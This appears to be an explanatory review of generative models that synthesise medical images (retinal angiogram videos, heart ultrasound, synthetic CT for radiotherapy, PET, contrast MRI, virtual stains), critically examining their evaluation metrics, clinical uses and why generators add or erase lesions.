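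Training then gives the marked areas extra weight. It steers the generator's internal activity towards them, and the discriminators judge them separately as well as judging the whole frame. A further loss compares small patches of the images:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(v,v^{+})}}{e^{s(v,v^{+})}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(v,v_j^{-})}}$$

Here $v$ is a numerical description of a patch in the generated frame, and $v^{+}$ describes the patch at the same place in the real angiogram (or, in a second version of the loss, in the photograph). The $v_j^{-}$ describe $N$ patches from other places, and $s$ measures similarity. The loss is small when the generated patch resembles its true counterpart more than the others. A misalignment of a few pixels barely changes a patch's description, so this loss tolerates shifts that could erase a microaneurysm under a pixel-by-pixel comparison. For the same reason,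 it does little to ensure that the microaneurysm appears in exactly the right place.

The mask seems to help. The baseline had an FVD of 1,804. Adding the patch loss lowered it to 1,611, applying that loss within the mask lowered it to 1,528, and using all the mask-based techniques together lowered it to 1,503. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the mask with outlines of the lesions, the FVD was 1,586. Their mask may work better than the outlines because it also covers many healthy vessels.

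But the mask gives no extra weight to an area of closed capillaries that stays dark throughout the examination, because the area hardly changes between the first frame and the last. Such areas are among the main things doctors look for in diabetic eyes. The mask can also miss a vein that brightens and fades between those two frames. It is available only during training, because it requires a real angiogram. In use, the generator has only the photograph, so it must infer hidden leaks without direct evidence, as the still-image generators do.

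### What Fundus2Video's scores mean

*Fundus to Fluorescein Angiography Video Generation as a Retinal Generative Foundation Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an FVD of 1497.12 and a PSNR of 11.77 dB for a later version, almost the same as the conference version's 1503.21 and 11.81 dB.

Fundus2Video's PSNR of 11.77 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 66 brightness levels out of 255. If the pixels of a real frame had a standard deviation of 50 levels, a plain grey rectangle with the right average brightness would score higher, at 14.2 dB. The videos obviously look far more like an angiogram than the rectangle does, but PSNR heavily penalises slightly displaced vessels and a wrong overall brightness. The low figure therefore does not prove that the videos are useless, but it does mean they should not be relied on as an accurate pixel-level record of what the dye would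 have shown.

The FVD is harder to interpret because it has no natural scale. Fundus2Video did better than three rival systems, the best of which scored 2,108 on the same test videos. But these were weak rivals because they were designed for other purposes, such as turning a map of labelled objects into a video.

The test set was also small, with about 52 videos (15% of 350 patients). In *Beyond FVD*, Luo, Favero and colleagues (2024) found that FVD needed more than 4,000 clips to settle within 5% of its value at 5,000 clips. FVD represents each clip with 400 numbers and uses estimates of how each number varies and how each pair varies together, which makes 80,200 quantities. About 52 videos are too few to estimate that many quantities reliably, and small samples push the score up. Calculating FVD between two sets of 52 real angiograms would roughly show how much of the 1,497 comes from sample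 size alone.

FVD responds weakly to faulty motion, and using more clips would not fix this. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) traces the weakness to the network used to compute the score, which is more sensitive to how frames look than to flicker between them. With a newer video network, flicker affects the score more than appearance does. Developers of synthetic angiograms could easily adopt that version, but it would still not check whether arteries fill before veins.

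One ophthalmologist compared 50 of the synthetic videos with the real angiograms and rated each synthetic video from 1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor). The average was 2.12, with a standard deviation of 1.07. If the ratings were whole numbers, at least one video in ten must have been rated 3 or worse to produce that average and spread. Each rating combined blood flow, lesion changes, coherence, stability and artefacts, so it cannot be used to tell how often the videos showed the leaks correctly.

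### FFA Sora: a video from a written report

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained FFA Sora to turn a written angiography report into a video (*FFA Sora*, *JAMA Ophthalmology*). They built it on Open-Sora Plan, an open-source project separate from OpenAI's Sora, and intend it mainly for teaching and data sharing. It could not replace angiography, because a video made from a report cannot contain any reliable finding about the patient that is not in the report.

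The system uses latent diffusion. Its autoencoder compresses the video and applies wavelet transforms to separate broad, gradual changes in brightness from fine edges. The broad component bypasses the main part of the network, which saves computation. The autoencoder's filters span several frames, and each compressed frame depends only on the current and earlier frames.

The diffusion model is a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots. Self-attention lets the model use information from other parts of the video and other moments when generating each part, and cross-attention lets it use the encoded text of the report. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the transformer's output into 21 frames of 512 by 512 pixels. Fine-tuning the transformer took about 72 hours on a single graphics processor.

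Wu and colleagues used 3,625 angiogram videos recorded at a hospital in China between 2016 and 2019. They used 2,851 for training, 387 for validation and 387 for testing, and split the videos by patient so that both of a patient's eyes stayed in the same set.

The weakest part of Wu and colleagues' design is its treatment of time. The model needs videos of equal length, so they made each one 21 frames long, keeping only the last 21 frames of longer recordings. The angiograms used for Fundus2Video average about 52 frames per patient. In a recording of that length, the rule would discard the first 31 frames, which show the arteries and veins filling. Wu and colleagues write that their generated videos show the entire examination, with an emphasis on the venous and late phases. For long recordings, that emphasis is a direct result of discarding the early frames.

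The program added frames to shorter recordings by blending each pair of neighbouring frames. A blend can show something that never happens in an eye. If a vein has a brightness of 40 in one frame, before the dye arrives, and 200 in the next, the frame halfway between them shows the whole vein at an even 120, whereas a real vein fills in streaks along its length. Blending a small leak with a large one produces a small bright patch with a dim halo instead of a medium-sized patch.

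The rule also ignores the time between frames. Photographers take angiogram frames at irregular intervals, so one step may span a second and another several minutes, and the model cannot tell them apart. This matters because the reports describe timing. The example that Wu and colleagues print begins by noting that arterial filling and venous return times were basically normal. A model trained on late frames could learn almost no link between those words and the images. Fundus2Video has a milder form of the same problem. Its training videos contain four randomly chosen frames from each of three phases, so it can learn the order of the phases but not their speed.

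### How realistic are FFA Sora's videos?

Wu and colleagues report four automatic scores and a human rating:

| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FVD | distance between the sets of synthetic and real videos; lower is closer | 2273 |
| LPIPS | difference from the matching real video, as judged by a neural network trained on images; 0 means identical | 0.48 |
| VQAScore | how well the video fits the report, according to a model that answers questions about images; 1 is best | 0.61 |
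| BERTScore | similarity in meaning between the original report and one that software writes from the synthetic video; 1 is best | 0.35 |
| Reader score | average rating by three ophthalmologists, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) | 1.57 |

An earlier version of the paper, *FFA Sora, video generation as fundus fluorescein angiography simulator* (2024), reports an FVD of 329.78, about a seventh of the later figure, although all the other scores are the same. The team most likely recalculated FVD for the same videos with different software or settings. Luo and colleagues note that the score is very sensitive to such details. The 387 test videos are also too few for a stable result. Neither figure reliably measures realism, and the comparison with Fundus2Video's 1,497 means very little because the two systems differ in their test videos, sample sizes and video lengths.

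Comparing FFA Sora's LPIPS of 0.48 with Fundus2Video's better score of 0.20 is unfair, because FFA Sora works from a report, which doesn't fix the positions of the large vessels as Fundus2Video's input photograph does. Much of the difference that LPIPS measures is therefore variation between eyes. It is also partly intentional, since the FFA Sora team wanted videos that could not be traced to a patient and ran a retrieval test to check this.

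The BERTScore is more informative because it concerns the medical content. Wu and colleagues used FFA-GPT, the system that interprets angiograms, to write a report from each synthetic video, and then compared it with the report used as the prompt. A score of 0.35 suggests that much of the original report's content was lost, though some of that loss may have come from FFA-GPT. Its score on real angiograms would show how much of the loss is due to FFA Sora.

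The reader score is the most favourable result and needs the most caution. The three ophthalmologists who rated 50 videos all co-wrote the paper, one as first author, and knew the videos were synthetic. They agreed well (kappa 0.761), but agreement among colleagues who share an interest in the outcome is weak evidence of quality. The most experienced, with ten years of practice, gave the worst average score, 1.74, compared with 1.52 and 1.46 from the others.

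The rating scale is generous. A 2 means that the lesions are "basically consistent" with the text, yet the paper's example of a 2 lacks the growth of fibrous tissue that was a key feature of the report. An average of 1.57 could therefore include a fair number of videos that omit an important sign of disease. Such a video could still help a student who already knows what the report describes, but it would be a bad addition to a training set, because the software would learn to link the name of a lesion with a picture that does not contain it.

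### Heart ultrasound

Ultrasound of the heart provides a better test of synthetic motion, because doctors summarise the motion in a number. The ejection fraction (EF) is the percentage of blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, expels with each beat:

$$\text{EF}=\frac{\text{EDV}-\text{ESV}}{\text{EDV}}\times 100$$

Ejection fraction (EF) is the share of blood that a ventricle pumps out when it contracts. It is calculated from the ventricle's volume when full (EDV) and its volume after it contracts (ESV), so a ventricle that goes from 120 to 50 millilitres has an EF of 58%. Researchers can train software on synthetic videos alone to estimate EF, then test it on real patients.

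In *EchoFlow*, Reynaud, Gomez and colleagues (2025) did this in stages. Their system first generates a still frame of a synthetic heart, and a filter rejects the frame if it looks too much like a heart in the training set. A second generator then animates the frame to match a requested EF, producing 64 frames. They trained this generator on real two-second clips, each long enough to show at least one complete heartbeat. The frames in each clip are evenly spaced in time, so the generator can learn how fast a heart moves, whereas FFA Sora's training data did not allow it to learn how fast dye moves.

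Both generators use flow matching, a relative of diffusion that follows a straight path between noise and data:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\|^2\big]$$

In these formulas, $x_0$ is a compressed real image or video, $x_1$ is random noise, and $x_t$ is a mixture of the two, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The network $v_\theta$ learns to estimate $x_1-x_0$, the direction from the data to the noise, from any such mixture. To make a new video, the program starts from noise and moves in the opposite direction in 100 steps, which takes about three seconds. An earlier diffusion system for heart ultrasound took 279 seconds.

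The main test used 1,277 real videos from EchoNet-Dynamic, a public collection. Software trained on real videos estimated EF with an average error of 3.98 percentage points, compared with 4.05 for software trained only on EchoFlow's privacy-filtered videos. The gap is too small to matter clinically. Training on videos from two earlier generators gave errors of 6.02 and 4.55 points, so the technology has improved quickly.

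Results for children also look close but are harder to trust. In one view of the heart, the software trained on real videos has a lower root mean square error than the software trained on synthetic ones (5.71 against 6.09), but also a lower R², the share of the variation in EF that the estimates explain (0.68 against 0.72). On a single test set, a lower root mean square error always means a higher R², so the two results probably come from different groups of children.

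The EchoNet-Dynamic result is the strongest evidence here that synthetic medical video can be useful, but it depends partly on real data beyond the images. The generated hearts did not always pump as requested, so Reynaud and colleagues ran an existing EF estimator on every synthetic video and used its output as the label. If that estimator was trained on real scans with expert measurements, as seems likely, the final software relied on experts' knowledge through the labels as well as through the images. The finding is still useful to a hospital that wants to share a training set, but it does not show that a generator can work without expert measurements.

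EF is also relatively easy to reproduce because it depends on the outline of a large chamber. EchoFlow's frames measure 112 by 112 pixels, about a twentieth of the area of FFA Sora's, and success at that size is little evidence that a generator could reproduce a microaneurysm. Reynaud and colleagues also used between 1,500 and 20,000 processor-hours on each of their video models, compared with the 72 hours for FFA Sora's transformer, so spending more on computing may close some of the gap between heart and eye videos.

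EchoFlow gives another reason to distrust FVD. With standard settings, its videos had an FVD of 28 on EchoNet-Dynamic. When Reynaud and colleagues made the generator follow the requested EF and starting frame more strictly, FVD worsened to 51, although FID, which scores individual frames, improved from 7.9 to 5.6. They chose the stricter setting, and the synthetic videos still nearly matched real data on the target task.

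Later systems have tried harder problems. *Echo-Path* (2025) generates videos of hearts with particular diseases. Software trained on these videos detected atrial septal defect, a hole between the heart's upper chambers, with up to 81.8% accuracy in real patients. For pulmonary arterial hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, it reached 75.4%, slightly below the 76.8% reached by software trained on an older generator's videos. The developers also used a small set of real videos to check the software during training, so the results did not depend on synthetic data alone.

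*ControlEchoSynth* (2025) generates one view of a patient's heart from another. Cardiologists estimate ejection fraction (EF) more reliably from two views, one showing two chambers and one showing four, but two-chamber recordings are scarce. Adding synthetic two-chamber videos to the training data improved the software's EF estimates. Like a synthetic angiogram, the synthetic view contains no new measurement of the patient, so it is a doubtful basis for measuring an individual's heart, even though it is reasonable to use for training software.

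### Endoscopy and surgery

Generators also exist for endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the body. Wu and colleagues cite *Endora* (2024), which its developers present as an endoscopy simulator, and list surgical simulation among the possible uses of synthetic video. EchoFlow's success may not carry over to either field, because a beating heart repeats the same movement in front of a nearly fixed probe. In endoscopy, the camera moves, so a generated polyp has to keep its shape and position as the view changes. In an operation, instruments cut and move tissue, and the steps have to follow a sensible order.

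Van Rijn and colleagues note that models of surgical video can do better when they take account of how a scene develops instead of treating each frame separately. Training such models on realistic frames in the wrong order could therefore make them worse. The equivalent of the EF test would be to train software on synthetic clips and measure whether it finds more polyps in real endoscopies, or recognises the stages of real operations more accurately.

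## Where else in medicine is one kind of scan made from another?

Some hospitals already plan cancer treatment on synthetic CT scans made from MRI scans, though synthetic angiograms have yet to reach routine care. *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology*, a 2026 review, reports that several institutions now routinely plan radiotherapy for prostate cancer using MRI alone. Researchers also make PET scans from other scans, predict what an MRI scan would show after an injection of contrast agent, and imitate the chemical stains that pathologists use on tissue, but these methods are further from routine use.

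Radiotherapy is ahead largely because clinicians use the synthetic image to calculate dose, which requires the tissue density along each beam to be about right. Physicists can estimate how much a given density error will change the dose, and they can check the result. A doctor searching a synthetic scan for disease has no similar safeguard, because a single invented or missing spot can change the diagnosis and the doctor can't tell from the image that anything is wrong.

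### CT made from MRI

Radiotherapy planning software needs a measure of how strongly each part of the body absorbs radiation. A CT scan measures this in Hounsfield units (HU), on a scale where air is −1,000 and water is 0. MRI doesn't measure it, so a generator predicts a Hounsfield value for every point from the MRI scan. Generators can also start from a cone-beam CT, a quick but less accurate scan that the treatment machine takes while the patient lies on the table. Clinicians can then adjust the plan to the patient's anatomy on that day.

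The synthetic CT doesn't have to look convincing. Images from MRCAT, a system sold by Philips, have visibly stepped shades of grey and lack pockets of air. Paavilainen and colleagues point out that correct alignment with the patient's anatomy matters more for the dose than the exact CT numbers.

### From an error in CT numbers to an error in dose

In *Determination of acceptable Hounsfield units uncertainties via a sensitivity analysis* (2023), Chourak, Barateau and colleagues measured how much such errors change the calculated dose. They used real CT scans of 39 men with prostate cancer to plan a treatment of 78 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) with seven X-ray beams. They then altered the CT numbers and recalculated the dose without changing the beams. In one test they added 200 HU inside a sphere 30 mm from the centre of the prostate, roughly where the rectum lies. With a sphere 30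 mm across, the calculated dose at the centre of the prostate fell by 0.5 Gy on average, or about 0.6%.

A rough sum shows why the effect is so small. An extra 200 HU means that the tissue absorbs about 20% more than it should, so a beam that crosses 30 mm of it loses as much strength as if it had crossed an extra 6 mm of water. A typical treatment beam weakens by about 4% per centimetre of water, so this one arrives about 2.4% weaker. If the seven beams contribute equally and only one crosses the sphere, the dose falls by

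$$78\ \text{Gy}\times\tfrac{1}{7}\times 0.024\approx 0.27\ \text{Gy}$$

The full calculation gave nearly twice that, perhaps because real plans use some beams more than others, but the size is similar.

A fainter error can do more harm if it covers a larger area. Suppose the generator makes all soft tissue 40 HU too dense, which a viewer would hardly notice. If every beam crosses 15 cm of this tissue, each meets the equivalent of 6 mm of extra water, and the dose falls by the full 2.4%, or 1.9 Gy. Physics studies cited in *Conditional Diffusion Models for CT Image Synthesis from CBCT*, a 2026 systematic review, similarly report that soft-tissue errors of 30 to 50 HU change the dose by 1% to 3%. Chourak and colleagues also found that the dose depended most on the soft tissue outside the pelvic organs, even though they altered it by at most 100 HU and the bones by up to 500 HU.

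The average error in CT numbers is an incomplete guide to the dose, because random errors mostly cancel along a beam's path while errors in the same direction add up.

Errors matter much more in proton therapy, because protons stop at a depth that depends on the density of the tissue in front of them, while X-rays weaken gradually. The same 6 mm error would shift the stopping point by about 6 mm, which could be enough to miss the far edge of a tumour or hit a healthy organ behind it.

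### How accurate are the best systems?

The best recent comparison is SynthRAD2025, a competition described by Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues (2026), in *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy*. Its data came from 2,362 patients at five European university hospitals, including 890 with both MRI and CT of the head and neck, chest or abdomen. The organisers planned a treatment on each test patient's real CT, recalculated the dose on the synthetic one, and compared the two doses with a score called the gamma index:

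$$\gamma(\mathbf r)=\min_{\mathbf r'}\sqrt{\frac{|\mathbf r-\mathbf r'|^2}{(2\ \text{mm})^2}+\frac{|D_s(\mathbf r)-D(\mathbf r')|^2}{(2\%)^2}}$$

Here $D_s(\mathbf r)$ is the dose at point $\mathbf r$ calculated from the synthetic CT, and $D(\mathbf r')$ is the dose at a nearby point $\mathbf r'$ calculated from the real one. A point passes if $\gamma$ is 1 or less, for example if the doses differ by 2% at the same place, or match exactly at places 2 mm apart.

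The organisers also scored a deliberately crude "synthetic CT" that treated the whole body as water:

| MRI-to-CT result | Average error in CT numbers | Points passing, X-rays | Points passing, protons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked system | 65 HU | 98.3% | 84.0% |
| Lowest-ranked of 12 systems | 146 HU | 82.5% | 55.2% |
| Body treated as water | 309 HU | 78.1% | 59.6% |

A pass rate of 98% is good, but the body in the water row, which has no bones or lungs, scores 78%, so the useful range of scores is narrow. The lowest-ranked system more than halved the error in CT numbers but still did worse than plain water for protons. Across patients and systems, CT-number error correlated only moderately with the X-ray pass rate (−0.50).

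The top system's X-ray pass rate also varied between patients, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Since no patient can score above 100%, a few must have scored far below 98%. The errors were concentrated where air or bone meets soft tissue. Starting from cone-beam CT was easier, and the best system for that task reached pass rates of 99.3% for X-rays and 88.6% for protons.

The winning MRI-to-CT system was a group of conventional networks trained to reduce the error at each point and to match anatomical features, without a discriminator. Diffusion models and their relatives had lower pass rates than both conventional networks and GANs. Only three of the 12 teams used them, so the lower rates may be due more to those teams than to diffusion. Another plausible explanation is that training on point-by-point error tends to average out uncertain detail. That can erase a microaneurysm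 from a synthetic angiogram, but an average density is a sensible input for a dose calculation.

Two studies of MRI Planner, a commercial product, show that large errors in CT numbers can have small effects on the dose. *Evaluating the Hounsfield unit assignment and dose differences* (Singhrao, Dugan and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 14 patients with head and neck cancer. The CT numbers for the cochlea, a tiny inner-ear structure surrounded by bone, were off by at least 80 HU on each side in 11 or more patients. The largest average dose difference in any structure was only 2.3%, but the standard deviation was 3 percentage points, so a few patients were probably off by more than 5%.

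Høiskar, Winter and colleagues (2025), in *Dosimetric evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging based synthetic computed tomography*, studied 20 patients with a prescribed dose of 68 Gy. The synthetic CT values for bone were off by a median of 298 HU, but the median dose difference was below 0.4 Gy for most structures. The main exception was the mouth in proton plans, at 1.8 Gy. Some of the disagreement arose because patients lay differently in the two scanners. In five patients, part of the lymph-node target doctors had outlined on the real CT fell outside the body on the synthetic one. The software may therefore be somewhat more accurate than these results imply.

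### What regulators have cleared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared several products that make synthetic CT. MRI Planner's clearance covers the brain, head and neck, and pelvis of adults, and only for X-ray treatment, which is consistent with the weaker proton results. In December 2025 the agency cleared ARTAssistant, which makes synthetic CT from either MRI or cone-beam CT. According to the FDA's summary (2025), its developers trained the generator on 560 image sets from China and tested it on 247 from the United States. They judged it by gamma pass rates and the overlap of organ outlines, and ran no clinical trial. The summary describes the pass rates as acceptable but doesn't report them.

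Skipping a trial is easier to defend here than for a diagnostic scan, because the dose comparison tests the image for its clinical use. Developers can also set a pass mark in advance. Another product had to reach a median gamma pass rate of at least 95% under the 2% and 2 mm rule, according to a record reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics. The best SynthRAD2025 systems comfortably exceeded that figure on average for X-ray treatment but fell well short for proton treatment.

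In March 2026, the FDA cleared a new version of syngo.via RT Image Suite, a radiotherapy program, with an improved generator of synthetic CT for the brain and pelvis. The software can also outline tumours that have spread to the brain. The FDA (2026) record comes close to separating calculation from detection outright, because it restricts the outlining tool to tumours that a clinician has already diagnosed and states that the tool does not detect new ones.

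Clinics can also check each patient's synthetic CT. Palmér, Persson and colleagues (2018), in *Cone beam CT for QA of synthetic CT in MRI only*, developed a way to do this with the cone-beam scan from the treatment machine. They copied the treatment plan from the synthetic CT onto that scan, recalculated the dose and compared the results. They validated the procedure on ten prostate patients. Cone-beam CT numbers are imperfect, but they come from a real X-ray measurement of the patient, so a serious density error in the synthetic CT should show up. Machines that combine the treatment beam with an MRI scanner generally have no cone-beam CT, so clinics that use them need another check.

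### Synthetic PET

PET scans map where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, often a form of glucose. Doctors use them to find tumours and to look for patterns of brain activity that suggest dementia. Some software turns a noisy PET scan, made with less tracer or in less time, into a cleaner one. Other software generates the whole PET scan from a CT or MRI scan.

Cleaning up a noisy PET scan is safer than generating one from CT or MRI, because the noisy scan contains a real, if poor, measurement of the tracer. The FDA cleared one such denoising product, SubtlePET, in 2018. CT and MRI mostly show anatomy, so the tracer uptake in a PET scan generated from them is a guess, much like the leaks in an image generated from a retinal photograph that doesn't show them. No cleared product seems to make a diagnostic PET scan from CT or MRI alone.

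Even the safer approach can introduce errors. In *DREAM*, a position paper on errors in AI-generated nuclear medicine images, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) show a cleaned-up PET scan with lesions that the reference scan does not contain. Another example, a PET scan made from MRI, showed too much glucose uptake in the temporal and parietal regions of the brain, which they warn could lead to an error in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. Because Alzheimer's usually lowers uptake there, the likelier mistake would be to miss the disease. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors happen. Xia and colleagues also note that nobody has firmly established that making PET from CT or MRI saves money or spares patients radiation in practice.

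Their paper also covers PET correction, which falls between calculation and detection. Tissue absorbs some of the tracer's signal before it reaches the detector, so a PET scanner has to correct for this, usually with a CT scan. When there is no real CT, a synthetic one can supply the tissue densities, and the final picture still comes from the measured signal. But some newer systems skip the density map and turn the uncorrected PET image directly into a corrected one. Xia and colleagues show that these systems can add false patterns of activity. The density map seems better where it is available, because its errors pass through a known calculation and a physicist can inspect it separately.

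### Contrast-enhanced MRI with little or no contrast agent

For many MRI scans, staff inject a contrast agent based on the metal gadolinium. In the brain, it leaks out where disease has damaged the vessel walls, and the area looks brighter on the scan. Doctors use this to find tumours and inflammation and to follow treatment. They have good reasons to use less gadolinium, because small amounts can stay in the body and some agents are dangerous for people with severe kidney disease.

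In an influential 2018 study, Enhao Gong and colleagues at Stanford scanned 60 patients without contrast agent, again after a tenth of the normal dose, and again after the full dose. They trained a network on ten patients to predict the full-dose scan from the other two scans, and tested it on the remaining 50. The predicted scans had a peak signal-to-noise ratio more than 5 dB higher than the low-dose scans. Two neuroradiologists rated 20 of the test patients' scans and found no significant difference in overall quality between the predicted and real full-dose scans. That is encouraging, but image quality ratings don't measure how often the network would lose a small tumour, and 20 patients are too few to show it.

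A tenth of the dose is much more useful than none, because even a faint signal shows where the agent has leaked. With no injection, a generator has to infer leakage from other signs, as it does for synthetic angiograms. The evidence for low-dose systems therefore doesn't support dose-free ones as strongly.

The FDA cleared a related product, AiMIFY, in 2024. It increases contrast in brain MRI scans taken with the standard dose of contrast agent, so its clearance does not support giving patients a smaller dose.

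### Tissue stains produced by software

To examine a biopsy, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue and stains it so that cell nuclei and other structures become visible under a microscope. Virtual staining replaces the chemicals with a generator. In the most common version, a microscope photographs the unstained slice as it glows faintly under ultraviolet light, and the generator turns that photograph into an imitation of a stained slice, which the pathologist reads in the usual way. This saves time and chemicals and leaves the tissue free for other tests, which matters when a biopsy is tiny.

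Yair Rivenson, Aydogan Ozcan and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this in 2019 on tissue from the salivary gland, thyroid, kidney, liver and lung. Pathologists who did not know which images were virtual found no major disagreements between the two kinds of image. This is better evidence than a test of whether images look real, because the pathologists compared what they could read from the images. But the study was small compared with the range of disease a pathology department sees.

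The group later imitated a stain for HER2, a protein doctors test for when choosing breast cancer drugs. This is harder because an ordinary stain mostly colours structures that are already faintly visible, while the HER2 stain marks a specific molecule that the unstained image may show only indirectly. If the generator colours the wrong cells, a patient could receive an unsuitable drug or miss a useful one.

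No virtual stain seems to have FDA clearance for diagnosing patients. However, virtual staining leaves the real slice intact, which is an unusually good safeguard. A pathologist who doubts the virtual stain can have the same tissue stained chemically and compare the two.

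## Why do image generators add or remove signs of disease?

A GAN's discriminator compares generated images with real ones. If tumours are rarer in the real images than in the generated ones, a tumour is a clue that an image is fake, so the generator can improve its score by leaving tumours out. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) warned of this soon after researchers began using GANs to turn MRI into CT and CT into PET.

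A short calculation shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose the translated images look perfectly real, a share $q$ of them show a tumour, and the share in the target collection is $p$. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated images, the best score it can give an image with a tumour is

$$D(\text{tumour})=\frac{p}{p+q}$$

If half the translated images show a tumour but only 10% of the target collection does, a tumour image scores 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17, and a healthy image scores 0.9 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.64. Erasing a tumour therefore nearly quadruples the score. Erasing tumours stops raising the score only when the two shares are equal ($q = p$), and by then the generator has erased the tumours of four in five sick patients.

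### What each training objective leaves open

In a plain GAN, nothing ties the output to the patient's own scan. CycleGAN adds the round trip, which should preserve a tumour because the second generator has to redraw it when translating the image back. But Cohen and colleagues point out that the first generator can encode the information needed for the return trip in its output. If it encodes the tumour's position in a pattern too faint to notice, the second generator can redraw the tumour even though the doctor sees a healthy brain in the translated image. Unpaired training also makes a mismatch in disease rates likely, since the two collections come from different patients.

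A conditional GAN such as pix2pix gives the discriminator the original scan along with the output, so the discriminator can penalise a healthy output for a patient with a tumour. The GAN trains on paired images, so the share of sick patients is the same in the source and target sets. However, if few of those pairs show tumours, the discriminator may learn little about how tumours should look.

Training on pixel error alone does not reward a generator for matching the image collection as a whole. The generator learns to predict each small area from its surroundings. It can still fail on a disease that was missing from its training data, and it tends to blur or erase small lesions when the paired training images are badly aligned.

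### The brain tumour experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested these three objectives on simulated brain scans from a public collection, BRATS2013. The task was to translate FLAIR images, a type of MRI that darkens fluid so that many lesions stand out, into T1 images, another standard type. From 1,700 image slices, half of them with tumours, they built the training sets from 1,400 and held out 300, of which 53% showed a tumour.

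They then varied the share of tumour images in the target set from 0% to 100% in 11 steps and trained one model per objective at each step, for 33 models in all. They used a small neural network with 80% accuracy, instead of a doctor, to classify the translated images as healthy or not. They also measured the average pixel difference between each translated image and the true T1 image.

CycleGAN changed the diagnosis most, and it produced more tumours when its target set contained more of them. It erased tumours when the target set consisted of healthy brains. When the target set consisted entirely of tumour images, it added tumours to healthy brains, sometimes in places where they were hard to spot.

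The classifier's results for the conditional GAN varied less, but that GAN's pixel error changed with the share of tumour images in the training set. In the printed examples from both GANs, the tumour gradually appears and grows as that share rises. The model trained only to reduce pixel error gave the most consistent results. It clearly failed only when the training set had no tumours, because it then could not translate the tumours in the test images. Training only on tumour images did not cause a similar failure, probably because each of those images also contains healthy tissue.

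The experiment exaggerates CycleGAN's disadvantage because CycleGAN's source images stayed at 50% tumours while the target share changed, whereas the other two methods always had matching shares. Cohen and colleagues call their main example a caricature. We also can't tell from the results how often generators add or remove tumours in practice, because the scans were simulated and the classifier used to assess the outputs was wrong one time in five. But the same classifier was used for every model, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the steady trend. The classifier also missed some of the damage. In some cases it gave the right answer for all 33 translations of a scan, even though the tumour visibly shrank or grew from one translation to the next.

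Cohen and colleagues concluded that doctors should not interpret translated images without proper tools to verify them, but they did not discourage using them to add to training data. The distinction is reasonable because a developer can test the finished software on real patients. Still, an image labelled "tumour" is a bad training example if the generator has erased the tumour.

Matching the shares during training does not solve the problem if the generator is later used on a different population. Suppose a faint mark in colour photographs of the retina is twice as common in eyes with a leak as in eyes without. In a hospital archive where 60% of eyes leak, 75% of the eyes with the mark have a leak. In a screening clinic where 5% leak, only about 10% do. Training on the archive favours drawing a leak wherever the mark appears, but in the clinic about nine in ten of those leaks would be false.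 Xia and colleagues describe the same danger in nuclear medicine, where a model trained on many images of liver lesions may add one to a healthy liver.

### Why diffusion models hallucinate too

Diffusion models have no discriminator, but they also learn to produce each kind of image about as often as it occurs in the training data. Suppose a scan cannot show whether a patient has a certain lesion, and 30% of patients with such a scan have it. A perfectly trained diffusion model would draw the lesion 30% of the time, whether or not the patient had it. It would invent a lesion in 21% of cases (0.7 × 0.3) and miss a real one in another 21%, so it would be wrong 42% of the time. A model that always drew healthy tissue would be wrong only 30% of the time, though every error would be a missed lesion.

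Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, show that some hallucination is unavoidable whatever the model. They study reconstruction, in which software computes an image from incomplete scanner data, as in a shortened MRI scan. Several realistic images may fit the same data. If $x$ and $x'$ are two of them and the software produces $\hat{x}$, then

$$\max\big(\|\hat{x}-x\|,\ \|\hat{x}-x'\|\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x-x'\|$$

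where the double bars measure the difference between two images. In other words, the output cannot be close to both. If one candidate has a cyst and the other doesn't, the software must risk a serious error for one of the two possible patients or produce a compromise that is wrong for both.

They also prove that any method whose outputs are realistic, fit the data and vary little from run to run will hallucinate some small details. The only way to lower this limit is to change the problem itself, for example by collecting more data from the patient. *The troublesome kernel* (2020), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, made the related argument that if a method accurately recovers two images that produce nearly the same scanner data, it will give false positives and false negatives on some inputs.

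Translating one kind of scan into another can be harder still. In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the FDA discuss making CT images from PET. The physics of the two scans differs so much that the training data cannot establish a single correct answer, so they expect hallucinations and advise against using generators for such tasks. The same objection applies to generating leaks that are not visible in a colour photograph.

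Diffusion models also make mistakes that are not inevitable given their training data. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) examined models trained on simple artificial data that formed separate clusters. At each step, a diffusion model estimates the score, which is the direction in which images become more probable. The true score changes abruptly between two clusters, but the network learned a gradual change, so some samples ended up in the empty space between them. When the researchers used the true score instead of the network's estimate, no samples ended up there. A medical equivalent might be an image of a half-formed lesion, between the healthy and diseased images in the training set.

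*Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) also attributes hallucinations to an overly smooth score. Its proposed fix, sharpening the score, reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. Hallucinations also depend on how the images are generated. DDIM, a popular alternative to the standard recipe, leaves out the fresh noise at each step. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) finds that samples first move towards the line between two nearby clusters and then along it. Fresh noise probably helps to push samples off the middle of that line.

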